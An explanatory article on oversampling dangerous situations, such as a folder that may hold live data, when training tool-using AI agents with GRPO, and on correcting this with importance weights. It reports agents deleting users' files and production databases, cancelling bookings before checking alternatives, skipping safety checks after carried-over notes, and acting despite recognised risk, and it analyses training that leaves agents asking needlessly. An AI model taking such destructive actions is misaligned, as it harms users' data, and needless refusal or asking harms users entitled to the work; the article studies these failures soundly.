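# Oversampling dangerous situations in agent training, and correcting for it with importance weights

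## Rare dangers and the training mix of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that completes a user's task step by step with tools, for example by reading files, running commands, sending messages and editing databases. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many practice tasks, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and an optimiser makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The training mix is the distribution from which developers draw the practice tasks and their environments. Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary use, so a mix that copied ordinary use would contain very few of them, and some developers add more. This oversampling gives the agent more chances to learn how to behave when a wrong step would do serious harm, but it also makes danger far more common in training than in actual use.

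The danger comes from tools that change something, because some changes can't be undone. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should, calls these commit tools and separates them from lookup tools, which only read, and verify tools, which check a condition. In one of its cases, a user wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then told the user that the rebooking had failed.

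The same risk arises when agents handle files. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that a request as simple as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run a command that destroys data. In July 2026 several developers reported such losses from a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, and the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents recorded the reports under the title *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on a Mac after giving the agent full access to the machine, and the developer Bruno Lemos said that it had cleared the tables of a live production database. In tests before release, OpenAI had found GPT-5.6 more inclined than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended, "though absolute rates remain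 low". Even rare deletions can do serious harm to the users affected, and their rarity makes the behaviour hard to train away.

### A folder that may hold live data

A hazard is a situation in which some action available to the agent would cause serious harm. For example, an agent freeing up disk space for a user might find a folder of data. The data are either live, meaning that someone still depends on them and has no other copy, or stale, meaning that nobody needs them. The agent can delete the folder or ask the user first.

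The hazards are the folders that hold live data. Asking the user about any folder carries a penalty of 1, because it interrupts the user and delays the job. Deleting stale data carries no penalty, and deleting live data carries a penalty of 200. Only the proportions matter, so destroying one live folder is as bad as asking 200 needless questions.

Before choosing, the agent looks at the folder and finds one of three signs. A clear danger sign, such as a program that wrote to the folder a minute ago, occurs only with live data. A clear safety sign, such as a note from the owner that the contents have been moved and can be deleted, occurs only with stale data. The third sign is an ambiguous name, such as "backup_old", which occurs with both but is twice as likely if the data are live. A folder with such a name is an ambiguous situation because the agent's observations fit both a hazard and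 a harmless case.

### How the agent learns from its own attempts

The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything the agent has seen so far. In a language model, the parameters determine the policy, and training changes them. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the user's instruction through every tool call to the final message. Rollouts are slow. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model built for coding and agentic work, reports that the median training rollout took about 12 minutes and roughly one in fifty took more than an hour. The reward is the number the scorer assigns to a rollout. In the folder example, the reward is −1 for asking, −200 for deleting live data, and 0 for deleting stale data. Training takes place in a sandbox, so deletions there harm nobody.

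The policy gradient turns rewards into changes of the parameters. For each rollout the trainer computes the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that rollout more probable. It multiplies this direction by the reward minus a baseline, and averages over rollouts:

update = average of (reward − baseline) × (direction that makes the rollout more probable)

Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's action, and a well-chosen baseline makes updates less noisy. In the folder example, no reward is above zero, so without a baseline an update from a live folder would lower the probability of asking, though less than it would lower the probability of deleting. With a baseline near the average reward, asking comes out better than expected and deleting much worse.

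Trainers of language models often get the baseline by having the agent attempt the same task several times. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method as Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward of the group of attempts. The trainer subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, replaces "reward − baseline" in the update. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts for each question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give 8 or 16 as the conventional group size.

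Suppose eight rollouts all reach the same live folder, and the agent asks in seven of them and deletes the folder in one. The mean reward is about −25.9. The reward for each rollout that asked is 24.9 above the mean, and the reward for the one that deleted is 174.1 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 65.8, gives advantages of +0.38 and −2.65.

That last division removes the effect of the penalty's size. If the penalty for deletion were 2 instead of 200, the advantages would be exactly the same, because a group with only two distinct rewards always standardises to the same pair of numbers for a given split. This is a serious distortion for an agent that has to weigh a rare disaster against frequent small nuisances, even without oversampling. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Bay and Yearick explain that subtracting only the mean keeps the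 update aimed at the average reward, up to a constant that the learning rate absorbs. The folder example assumes this variant, so the penalty keeps its full size of 200.

With or without the division, a group in which every rollout earns the same reward produces no update, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is therefore zero. For GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick prove that the update points from the wrong rollouts towards the right ones and is multiplied by the group's standard deviation. If m of G rollouts are right, that multiplier is √(m(G − m))/G. It is 0.5 when the group splits evenly, 0.33 when one rollout in eight is wrong, and zero when all eight are right or all eight are wrong.

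### Why rare hazards produce few updates

Suppose one task in a thousand involves a live folder, and each training step uses 256 tasks with eight rollouts each. A step then contains 0.256 live-folder tasks on average, or about one every four steps. Nearly all of the 2,048 rollouts in each step involve stale data.

Even when a live folder does turn up, its group of rollouts often provides no training signal. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes live data in only 5% of its rollouts. The probability that all eight rollouts avoid the error is 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the probability that all eight commit it is negligible. So only 34% of these groups contain both an error and a correct attempt to compare it with, and the trainer gets one such group about every twelve steps, or some 24,000 rollouts. The remaining groups are silent. Silent groups are common elsewhere too. Bay and Yearick put their share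 at 44% for groups of eight on a collection of more than 200,000 mathematics problems, though such problems are much more plentiful than live folders.

A 5% error rate is also too high to leave alone. If one task in a thousand involves a live folder, the agent destroys 50 folders in every million tasks. As the agent improves, it also has fewer errors to learn from. Once it errs in 1% of rollouts, fewer than 8% of the groups contain an error, and such a group appears only about once every fifty steps.

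A trainer can recover some of this without changing the mix. Groups of 16 would contain an error 56% of the time, and groups of 64, the size in *DeepSeekMath*, 96% of the time. But larger groups do not make live folders appear more often, and if every task gets them, nearly all the extra rollouts go to stale data. A trainer could instead keep sampling a single task until the rollouts include both a success and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the expected number of rollouts as 1/(e(1 − e)) − 1, where e is the error rate. That is about 20 rollouts at 5% and about 100 at 1%.

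Another popular technique, dynamic sampling, comes from *DAPO* (2025). The trainer discards every group whose rollouts all succeeded or all failed, and draws new tasks until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. This keeps the batch from shrinking, but as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, the trainer still has to run the rollouts for the tasks it discards. Dynamic sampling helps even less with hazards, because the replacement tasks come from the same mix. When a live folder is dropped because its rollouts all had the same result, its replacement is a stale folder 999 times in a thousand.

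Scale helps more. Reflection AI generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. With eight rollouts per task, a run that size would include about 12,500 live folders at the natural rate, and about 4,200 of those groups would contain an error if the agent kept erring 5% of the time. That is probably enough to teach one simple lesson about folders. For a hazard that arises once in a million tasks, the same run would produce only about four groups containing an error. The problem also predates language models. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) expected learning to be slow and noisy when rare, consequential events occur at their natural rate.

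Now let the developer raise the share of live folders in training to 20%.

| Average per training step (256 tasks, groups of eight) | Live folders are 0.1% of tasks | Live folders are 20% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Live folders | 0.26 | 51 |
| Groups containing an error, if the agent errs in 5% of rollouts | 0.09 | 17 |
| Groups containing an error, if the agent errs in 1% of rollouts | 0.02 | 4 |

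The number of useful groups grows 200-fold, while the agent gets about a fifth less practice on ordinary folders. Most developers would gladly accept that tradeoff.

OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its earlier coding models had been more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. Because these conflicts depend on what the user does, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits during reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for not reverting them. Reflection AI kept a safety environment at a fixed 5% of the training mix for one of the two models it later merged into Beam.

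### Shares, odds and strata

A stratum is a group of scenarios that the developer assigns its own share of the training mix. The folder example has two strata, live folders and stale folders. A real mix might have dozens, sorted by tool, type of harm or how obvious the danger is.

The deployment rate, p, is the share of real use that falls in a stratum, and the mix share, q, is the share of the training mix that the developer gives it. For live folders, p = 0.001 and q = 0.2; for stale folders, p = 0.999 and q = 0.8. The developer can choose q freely, but p depends on what users ask for and what their machines contain, so someone has to measure it. As an example of the effort involved, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and agents, partly to find out whether agents' actions are risky.

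A mix in which hazards have a larger share than in deployment is an enriched mix. The enrichment factor, k, measures how far the enrichment goes. It is the odds of a hazard in training divided by its odds in deployment:

k = [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)]

In training, the odds that a folder is live are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. In deployment they are 0.001 to 0.999, or about 0.001. Their ratio, k, is about 250. This is somewhat larger than the 200-fold increase in the share of live folders because stale folders are also less common in training. Odds are more convenient than shares here because a clue such as an ambiguous name multiplies the odds that the data are live by the same factor, whatever the odds were before.

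For simplicity, the example assumes that enrichment changes only how often live folders appear in training. Under this assumption, live folders look just as they do on users' machines, with the same mixture of danger signs and ambiguous names, and stale folders also look as they do there. Staged hazards rarely satisfy this assumption.

Even on this generous assumption, three questions arise. The first is how enrichment changes the agent's behavior. An agent trained where one folder in five is live, then deployed where one in a thousand is, might ask about folders it should delete. The second is how much of this change importance weights can repair. The trainer can multiply each task's contribution to the update by a mix weight, w = p/q, which is 0.005 for a live folder and about 1.25 for a stale one, so that live folders count as they would at their natural rate. But a weight as small as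 0.005 might also throw away the gain the developer wanted from enriching the mix. The third is what remains wrong after weighting if the developer has misjudged the natural rate p, or if the staged folders do not look like real ones.

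## Why the mix changes behaviour only where danger is ambiguous

An agent that trains on the enriched mix meets live folders 200 times as often as it will on users' machines. This need not change how it treats a folder whose status is clear. If a program wrote to the folder a minute ago, the data are live, however rare live folders are in general. The general rate matters when the agent can't tell whether a folder is live, because its best guess then depends on how often folders of that kind have turned out to be live. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, worked out the conditions under which this holds.

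### The argument and its conditions

Jiang and colleagues study training in which an algorithm chooses the sequence of practice environments, called a curriculum, usually picking the ones the agent can still learn most from. A curriculum changes how often the agent meets each kind of environment, such as an icy road, so training no longer matches use. They call this mismatch curriculum-induced covariate shift. A developer who raises the share of live folders by hand creates the same mismatch.

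The mismatch does harm only if, after some history, the best policy under the training mix differs from the best policy in deployment. The history, τ, is everything the agent has done and observed so far. The hidden facts, θ, are whatever the agent may not know about its environment, here whether the data are live. The value, V, is the reward the agent can expect from this point on if it follows the policy π. Without the bars and tildes of the original, the central equation is:

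V(π | τ) = Σ P(θ | τ) V(π | τ, θ) ∝ Σ P(θ) P(τ | θ) V(π | τ, θ)

Both sums run over every possible θ. On the left, P(θ | τ) is the posterior, the probability of θ given the history τ, and V(π | τ, θ) is the expected reward if θ holds. On the right, Bayes' rule splits the posterior into the prior P(θ), which is how common θ is before the agent has seen anything, and the likelihood P(τ | θ), which is how probable the history is if θ holds. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The omitted factor is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

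Enrichment changes only the prior, P(θ). The likelihood describes how live and stale folders look, and V(π | τ, θ) describes what happens when the agent acts on a folder of a given kind, so neither depends on the mix.

Suppose that only one θ could have produced the history. Every other term in the sum is zero, and the prior multiplies the value of every policy by the same positive number, so the best policy is the same under both mixes. This requires both mixes to give the true θ some probability, because a prior of zero would make the only remaining term zero too. If more than one θ is still possible, the prior affects how much weight each one gets, and a different prior can make a different action best.

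In the 2022 paper, the one surviving θ has a likelihood of exactly 1. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) relaxes this to any likelihood above zero, which makes the argument much more useful. Not every live folder has to show a recent write by a program, as long as no stale folder ever does.

The conclusion also depends on the agent being able to choose its action after each history separately, so that what it learns about one kind of folder doesn't change what it does with the others. Training must also find the best policy. Neither is safe to assume for a language model.

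### The folder under both mixes

Deleting a folder that is live with probability x has an expected loss of 200x, and asking has a loss of 1. Asking is therefore better whenever x is above 1/200, or 0.005.

The folder name "backup_old" doubles the odds that the data are live. In deployment, the odds rise from about 0.001 to about 0.002, a probability of about one in 500. In the enriched mix, they rise from 0.25 to 0.5, a probability of one in three.

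| What the agent finds | Probability of live data in deployment | Best action | Probability of live data in the enriched mix | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program wrote to the folder a minute ago | 1 | Ask | 1 | Ask |
| The name "backup_old" | 0.002 | Delete | 0.33 | Ask |
| The owner's note that the contents have moved | 0 | Delete | 0 | Delete |

When a folder's name is ambiguous, deleting it carries an average penalty of 0.4 in deployment and about 67 in the enriched mix. An agent that has learned the best policy for the enriched mix will ask about every such folder, and in deployment the penalty for asking about them all is two and a half times the penalty for deleting them all. Deleting them all does destroy two live folders in every thousand. If that is intolerable, the penalty of 200 for destroying a live folder is too low, because the comparison depends on that figure.

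An enrichment factor of only 2.5 is enough to reverse the choice. At that point, live folders make up 0.25% of the mix and the posterior for "backup_old" passes 0.005.

Real signs are seldom as clean as the note or the recent write, but the argument also holds for noisier ones. Suppose a sign is L times as likely on live folders as on stale ones. The agent should ask if L is above about 5 in deployment, or above about 0.02 in the enriched mix. If a danger sign is ten times as likely on live folders, the agent should ask under both mixes. If a safety sign is a hundred times as likely on stale folders, it should delete under both. The right action differs only when L is between about 0.02 and 5. The ratio of these thresholds is 250, the enrichment factor k, so the further a developer enriches the mix, the stronger the evidence must be before the mix stops mattering.

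### The fruit-choice experiment

Jiang and colleagues tested the argument in a small game. The agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors on the way, and eats either an apple or a banana in the last room. Only one fruit is correct in each level, and the agent can't observe which. A correct apple gives a reward of 3, a correct banana gives 10, and the wrong fruit gives nothing. In the reference distribution, the apple is correct 70% of the time.

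An agent that always eats the apple earns 2.1 on average, and one that always eats the banana earns 3.0. The best agent therefore eats the banana, even though it is usually the wrong fruit. The apple becomes the better choice only if it is correct in more than 10 of 13 levels (77%). As with the folder, a small change in the mix would reverse the choice, since it would only need to multiply the odds that the apple is correct by about 1.4.

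The experiment compared three ways of training agents for 200 million steps, with ten runs of each. The first, called domain randomisation, sampled levels at their natural rates. The second used a curriculum that replayed the levels on which the agent seemed to fall furthest short of the best possible result, and this curriculum controlled both the rooms and the correct fruit. The third used the same curriculum for the rooms but kept the apple correct in 70% of levels.

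Agents trained at the natural rates levelled off at an average reward of about 1.0, since they struggled to get through the rooms. Agents trained under the unrestricted curriculum did worst. The curriculum kept switching the correct fruit to make them fail, and they never settled on the banana. With the apple fixed at 70%, agents learned to eat the banana whenever they solved a level, and they also solved more complicated layouts.

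This fits both sides of the argument, since the curriculum could safely change the number of rooms, which the agent discovers as it goes, but not the hidden fruit. Leaving the mix alone did not solve the problem either. However, the experiment tests enrichment only indirectly. No agent trained on a steady but wrong share of apples, so some of the damage may have come from the swings in that share. Jiang and colleagues did find that the harm shrank when they set the apple's probability to 0.5 or 0.3, further from the switching point of 77%. This is expected from the posterior argument, because a larger shift is then needed to reverse the agent's choice. They also built a correction called SAMPLR for hidden facts that affect more than the final reward, and tested it on icy roads. An earlier method, OFFER, used importance weights.

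### When the agent can't keep its cases apart

An agent might be so limited that it has to treat every folder the same way. At the natural rate, the average loss per folder is 0.2 for always deleting and 1 for always asking, so the agent would delete everything, including folders that a program was writing to. In the enriched mix, the average loss for always deleting is 40, so the agent would ask about everything, including folders with the owner's note. The mix determines what this agent does, even though the evidence is as clear as before.

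Statisticians call this model misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters can represent the truth. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) reviews the results, which go back to work by Shimodaira in 2000. If the model can represent the truth, an ordinary unweighted fit finds it even when the training inputs have the wrong frequencies. An unweighted fit of a misspecified model suits the training distribution, and may be far from the best fit for the inputs it receives in use. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that weighting makes learning less efficient when the model can represent the truth.

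These theorems apply when the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. That holds when the signs of danger are clear, but not for the name "backup_old", where oversampling raises the probability of live data from 0.002 to 0.33. A more flexible model can't fix this, because it would only learn the 0.33 more exactly.

A large language model can represent separate habits for separate folders, but it may not form them, because all its habits share the same parameters. An update that makes the agent ask about a live "backup_old" also changes, to some degree, what it does with a stale "backup_old" that has an owner's note inside, because the two histories share most of their words.

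*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a spillover, though through written notes rather than training. Agents did harmless chores, such as deleting a stale to-do file, and the user told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents wrote themselves notes about this and took the notes into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks. A model judge put the median stakes of the chores at 2 out of 10 and of the later tasks at 9. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in under 1% of episodes. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81% and Opus in 35 to 58%, depending on the tasks. The agents could see the difference in stakes but still carried the habit over. The experiment doesn't show whether a habit learned through a parameter update would spread more narrowly or more widely than one from a note that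 the agent reads at the start of each session.

The mix can also determine what an agent does by default in unfamiliar cases. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text models on eight datasets, then gave them inputs less and less like the training data. The predictions tended to drift towards a constant, close to the best answer a model could give without seeing the input. For an agent deciding whether to delete a folder, that answer is to delete if dangerous folders appear at their natural rate in training, and to ask if they are oversampled. So an agent that finds a lock file from an obscure database program might follow the default from its training mix, even if an expert would know from the file that the data are live. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to cause errors,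 and their networks were much smaller than the models behind today's agents. The result is still a good reason to expect the mix to have some influence when the evidence is clear but unusual.

### When training stops short of the best policy

The argument compares the best policies, but real training stops at a policy near the best. Such a policy can still ignore the intended goal, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In one of their games, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that runs to the corner does almost as well as one that looks for the cheese. They prove that if rewards run from 0 to 1 and mazes with the cheese elsewhere make up at most a share ε of training, then some policy within ε of the best possible score ignores the cheese.

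Ordinary training did produce such mice. In this game and another with keys and chests, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until revealing levels made up about 10% of the mix. In a third game, 1% was enough to stop this. The mix changed the agents' behaviour even though nothing in these games was ambiguous, since the agent could see the whole maze, including the cheese.

Enrichment can help when the danger is clear, because it makes the average loss from accidents larger. If one accident carries a penalty of 200, an agent that deletes every folder loses an average of 0.2 per folder at the natural rate, and an optimiser may well stop before it corrects so small a loss. In the enriched mix, the same agent loses an average of 40 per folder.

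The right behaviour is harder to learn when a folder is clearly safe to delete. Suppose one stale folder in ten carries the owner's note. In the enriched mix, switching from always deleting to always asking reduces the average penalty from 40 to 1. Learning to delete where there is a note reduces it by only another 0.08. A trainer could easily stop before the agent learns this, leaving it to ask needlessly despite clear evidence that deletion is safe. The group method of training makes this more likely, because a group in which all eight rollouts ask produces no update, so the agent doesn't learn from it that deletion would have been fine.

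*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) reports that models learn slowly where the same context can have several continuations, and that greater scale reduces the problem but doesn't quite remove it. According to the paper, the effect will probably persist particularly in fine-tuning on data unlike the original training data. If this carries over to reinforcement learning, an agent might still treat "backup_old" much as it did before training, long after it has learned the clear signs. The mix would then change its behaviour less than one would expect from the posteriors of 0.002 and 0.33.

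### Hazards that only one distribution contains

If the training mix contains no live folders, the argument gives no protection, however clear the evidence is once the agent is in use. A program writing to the folder proves that the data are live, but the agent has never seen this sign, and its reward has never depended on how it responds to it. Jiang and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested them. When the original mix contained no revealing mazes, a curriculum that could only replay mazes from that mix had nothing to amplify. A curriculum that edited mazes could prevent the failure, provided its edits could create revealing ones. Likewise, a developer who has never recorded a particular accident has to invent the hazard before raising its share of the training mix.

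Invented hazards carry the opposite risk. Suppose the developer stages a kind of live folder that no user's machine contains. If it looks unlike anything the agent will meet, it does little direct harm to the agent's choices. But if it resembles a common harmless folder, the agent learns to give weight to a possibility that never occurs in deployment. The staged folder adds a second explanation for what the agent has seen, so a history that is conclusive in deployment can be ambiguous in training.

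### Ambiguity that a look would remove

So far the agent could only ask or delete, but real agents can also list the files, read the logs or search for programs that use the folder. Jiang and colleagues allow for this by counting a fact as hidden when the environment is random or when finding out would take too much effort.

Suppose looking carries a penalty c and always reveals whether the data are live. After looking, the agent asks about live folders and deletes stale ones. For "backup_old" in deployment, the expected penalty is c plus 0.002, against 0.4 for deleting straight away. In the enriched mix it is c plus 0.33, against 1 for asking. If c is below about 0.4, looking is best under both mixes, so the agent treats the folder the same way. Between 0.4 and 0.67, the enriched mix favours looking and deployment favours deleting. Above 0.67, the choice is again between asking and deleting.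 Being able to check at a small penalty therefore removes most of the harm that enrichment can do, and reading a log usually carries a far smaller penalty than interrupting a person.

That helps only if agents look. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 nearly always made the necessary check when they had no misleading notes. Another Claude model, Sonnet 5, skipped it about a third of the time, even without notes, on tasks where it had to carry out a batch of reviewed decisions, one of them harmful. Some developers explicitly ask for such checks. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the agent to investigate unfamiliar files before deleting them, because they may be work in progress. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tested agents on eleven tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects.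 For example, one deployment script copied the source code to another directory and then deleted the original. Under the ordinary setup, no agent reliably prevented the damage.

Agents can also look too often. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) built a task much like the folder example. An agent has to read a data file whose format it doesn't know, though the file's name gives a hint. It can test the format first or run its code on a guess, and the relative penalties for the two vary from task to task. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GRPO. The trained agent always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, whatever the penalties. When they gave it estimated probabilities for each format, in training and in use, it sometimes guessed first, and its average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

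Ding and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning did not teach the agent the frequencies in its training data. That may be slightly too strong, since training cut the average number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the posteriors as predictions of what an agent will do. In theory, the agent learns that a "backup_old" folder is live one time in three and then weighs the consequences, but an actual agent may just learn to ask.

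### Evidence that the model doesn't use

In the equation, τ contains everything the agent has observed, and the ideal agent uses all of it. But a language model may fail to use a decisive line in its context, such as one in a log it printed forty steps earlier.

Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured a gap of this kind in *SafetyALFRED*. They put hazards into simulated kitchens, such as a phone lying in a sink, and tested eleven models both as judges of a scene and as agents doing a household task in it. Given a full text description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro named 92.5% of the hazards as a judge but dealt with 60.1% as an agent. For fire hazards both figures were 100%, while for unsanitary conditions they were 92.9% and 28.6%. The model had the same description in both roles, so ambiguous evidence can't account for the difference.

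Inattention is only one possible reason. A judge is asked whether there is a hazard, which prompts it to look for one. The agent may also have noticed the hazard and carried on with its task. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use risky third-party add-ons, distinguishes agents that show no sign of recognising a risk from agents that report the risk and take the dangerous step anyway.

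Even when a model uses the evidence, it may not combine it with the base rate as Bayes' rule requires. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how models judge whether a text is AI-written when the prompt states the share of AI texts. When that share changes, an ideal observer would shift its log-odds by the same amount for every text. After post-training, the models in five of six families shifted by more than that, and by different amounts for different texts. Part of this may reflect a general tendency toward more extreme judgments. Still, a model that reacts this way to a stated rate can hardly be relied on to keep a learned rate separate from the evidence.

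To predict what an agent will do, we should ask how ambiguous the danger is given only the parts of the history that influence its action. By this measure, the mix matters in more situations. If the agent overlooks the recent write, it treats a live folder like any other "backup_old". An agent with the habits of the natural mix then deletes the folder, while one with the habits of the enriched mix asks. Enrichment here protects the user from the agent's inattention, but it also makes the agent ask needlessly when it has overlooked the owner's note.

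The two kinds of ambiguity need different remedies, and a developer can often tell them apart with a test like that of Torres-Fonseca and colleagues. The developer gives a separate copy of the model the same history and asks it whether the data are live. If the copy answers correctly where the agent went wrong, the evidence was sufficient, and the agent needs more practice in finding and using it, which an enriched mix can supply. If neither the copy nor a careful human can tell, more practice won't help, and the right choice depends on how often such folders are live in actual use.

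## How oversampling raises the implied cost of an accident

An agent may learn to ask about every folder named "backup_old" because such folders were often live in training, or because the penalty for deleting a live one was very large. The agent's choices alone aren't enough to tell which, since making hazards more frequent changes the best policy in the same way as increasing the penalty for accidents. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how to convert a change in frequency into an equivalent change in penalty.

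### Exchanging frequency for cost

Elkan studied classifiers, programs that sort examples into classes, in cases where one kind of error does more harm than the other. For instance, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it bears the whole loss if the payment is fraudulent. In the folder example, asking corresponds to classifying the data as live, and deleting to classifying them as stale.

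Deleting a live folder is worse than asking about it by 199, because asking also carries a penalty of 1. Weighing this net loss against the penalty of 1 for a needless question gives the same threshold as before, 1/(1 + 199), or 0.005.

Elkan insists on measuring every cost from the same baseline, and points to a mistake in a German credit dataset that researchers use for testing. Its cost table assigns a cost of 0 to turning away a bad customer and 1 to turning away a good one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. An agent's question interrupts the user whether or not the data turn out to be live, so a developer who dropped the penalty for asking when they are live would repeat the mistake.

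Elkan's first theorem concerns a learner that acts at one threshold, t₀, when the developer wants it to act at another, t. The developer can leave the learner alone and multiply the number of harmless training examples by

[t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − t₀) / t₀]

Standard classifiers aim for accuracy, so they act at a probability of 0.5. To make such a classifier act at 0.005, the developer keeps one in every 199 stale folders. This works because dropping stale folders multiplies the odds of live data by the same factor for every folder, as long as the stale folders that remain resemble the ones dropped.

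Rebalancing is thus a way to make a learner account for costs it would otherwise ignore. The agent in the folder example already accounts for them because its reward includes the penalty of 200. Its threshold for acting is already 0.005 before any oversampling, so oversampling dangerous situations counts the penalty a second time.

To see by how much, let E_live and E_stale be a policy's average losses on live and stale folders. Its average loss in training is

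q E_live + (1 − q) E_stale = [(1 − q)/(1 − p)] × [k p E_live + (1 − p) E_stale]

The factor in front is about 0.8 for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The last bracket is the average loss in deployment, except that losses on live folders count k times. With k at 249.75, deleting a live folder counts as a loss of 49,950, and asking about it counts as roughly 250. The agent trained on the enriched mix therefore acts as if the net loss from deleting live data were about 49,700 instead of the true 199. In deployment it will ask whenever the real chance of live data is above roughly 1 in 50,000.

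That implied cost is a side effect of setting the share of live folders at 20%, which the developer did to get enough useful groups. The exaggeration is also greater for rarer hazards, even when the harm is mild. If a hazard that occurs once in a million tasks is given the same 20% share, its enrichment factor is about 250,000.

### How group normalisation hides the penalty

The figure of 49,700 depends on the trainer using rewards at their full size. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes that size. When one rollout in eight deletes the folder, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, however large the penalty is.

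A bigger penalty doesn't help even when the other seven rollouts earn different rewards. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that as one reward in a group of G becomes more extreme, its advantage approaches √(G − 1) in size and all the others approach 1/√(G − 1), so the differences among the others shrink toward zero. For eight rollouts these limits are again 2.65 and 0.38. Suppose each question carries a penalty of 1, and seven rollouts leave a live folder alone, four after asking one question and three after asking five. If the eighth also leaves it alone after one question, the advantages for asking one question and asking five differ by about 2.1. If it deletes the folder, they differ by 0.06, and the agent learns almost nothing about asking fewer questions.

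For ambiguous folders, the division changes which action the agent learns. All eight rollouts in a group concern the same folder, so the data are live in all of them or in none. The agent sees only the name "backup_old", so it deletes equally often in both kinds of group. Bay and Yearick prove an identity for groups with two distinct rewards, which implies that updates from both kinds then have the same average size. Live folders push the agent towards asking and stale ones push it towards deleting, so it learns to ask only if more than half of the "backup_old" folders in training are live. This is the 0.5 threshold of a standard classifier, and it does not depend on the penalty of 200.

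| Implied net loss from deleting live data (true figure: 199) | Natural mix | Enriched mix |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer subtracts the group's mean | 199 | 49,700 |
| Trainer also divides by the group's standard deviation | 1 | 250 |

With the division, the stakes affect training only through the share of live folders in the mix. At the natural rate, the agent would delete a folder that had a 40% chance of holding live data. In the enriched mix, the implied net loss is close to the true value of 199, and the agent deletes "backup_old", which is the right choice in deployment. The match would be exact if live folders made up 16.6% of the mix. Adding mix weights to this trainer would hurt, because live folders would count at their natural rate again and the implied net loss would fall back to 1.

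The division can also inflate trivial penalties. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that, in agents trained with GRPO, the division cancels the coefficient on a minor reward term whenever that term accounts for most of the reward differences within a group. Suppose all eight rollouts ask about a live folder, and one of them also makes a malformed tool call with a penalty of 0.1. That rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had destroyed the data.

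### What happens when trainers change the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO partly because dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. This extra weight helps slightly with hazards. A group of eight with one deletion gets 1.5 times the weight of an evenly split group, but that makes up for little of the lost factor of 199.

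Dropping the division makes little difference on mathematics problems. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, against 52.6% for the standard method. That gap is no larger than the spread between runs. This is weak evidence about accidents, because every wrong answer to a mathematics problem carries the same penalty.

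Graded rewards are a closer comparison. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives similar advantages to a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and to a group with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Training improved faster and peaked higher with a fixed scaling factor. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also reports better results without the division when rewards were graded and noisy, but little effect when they were sparse and exact.

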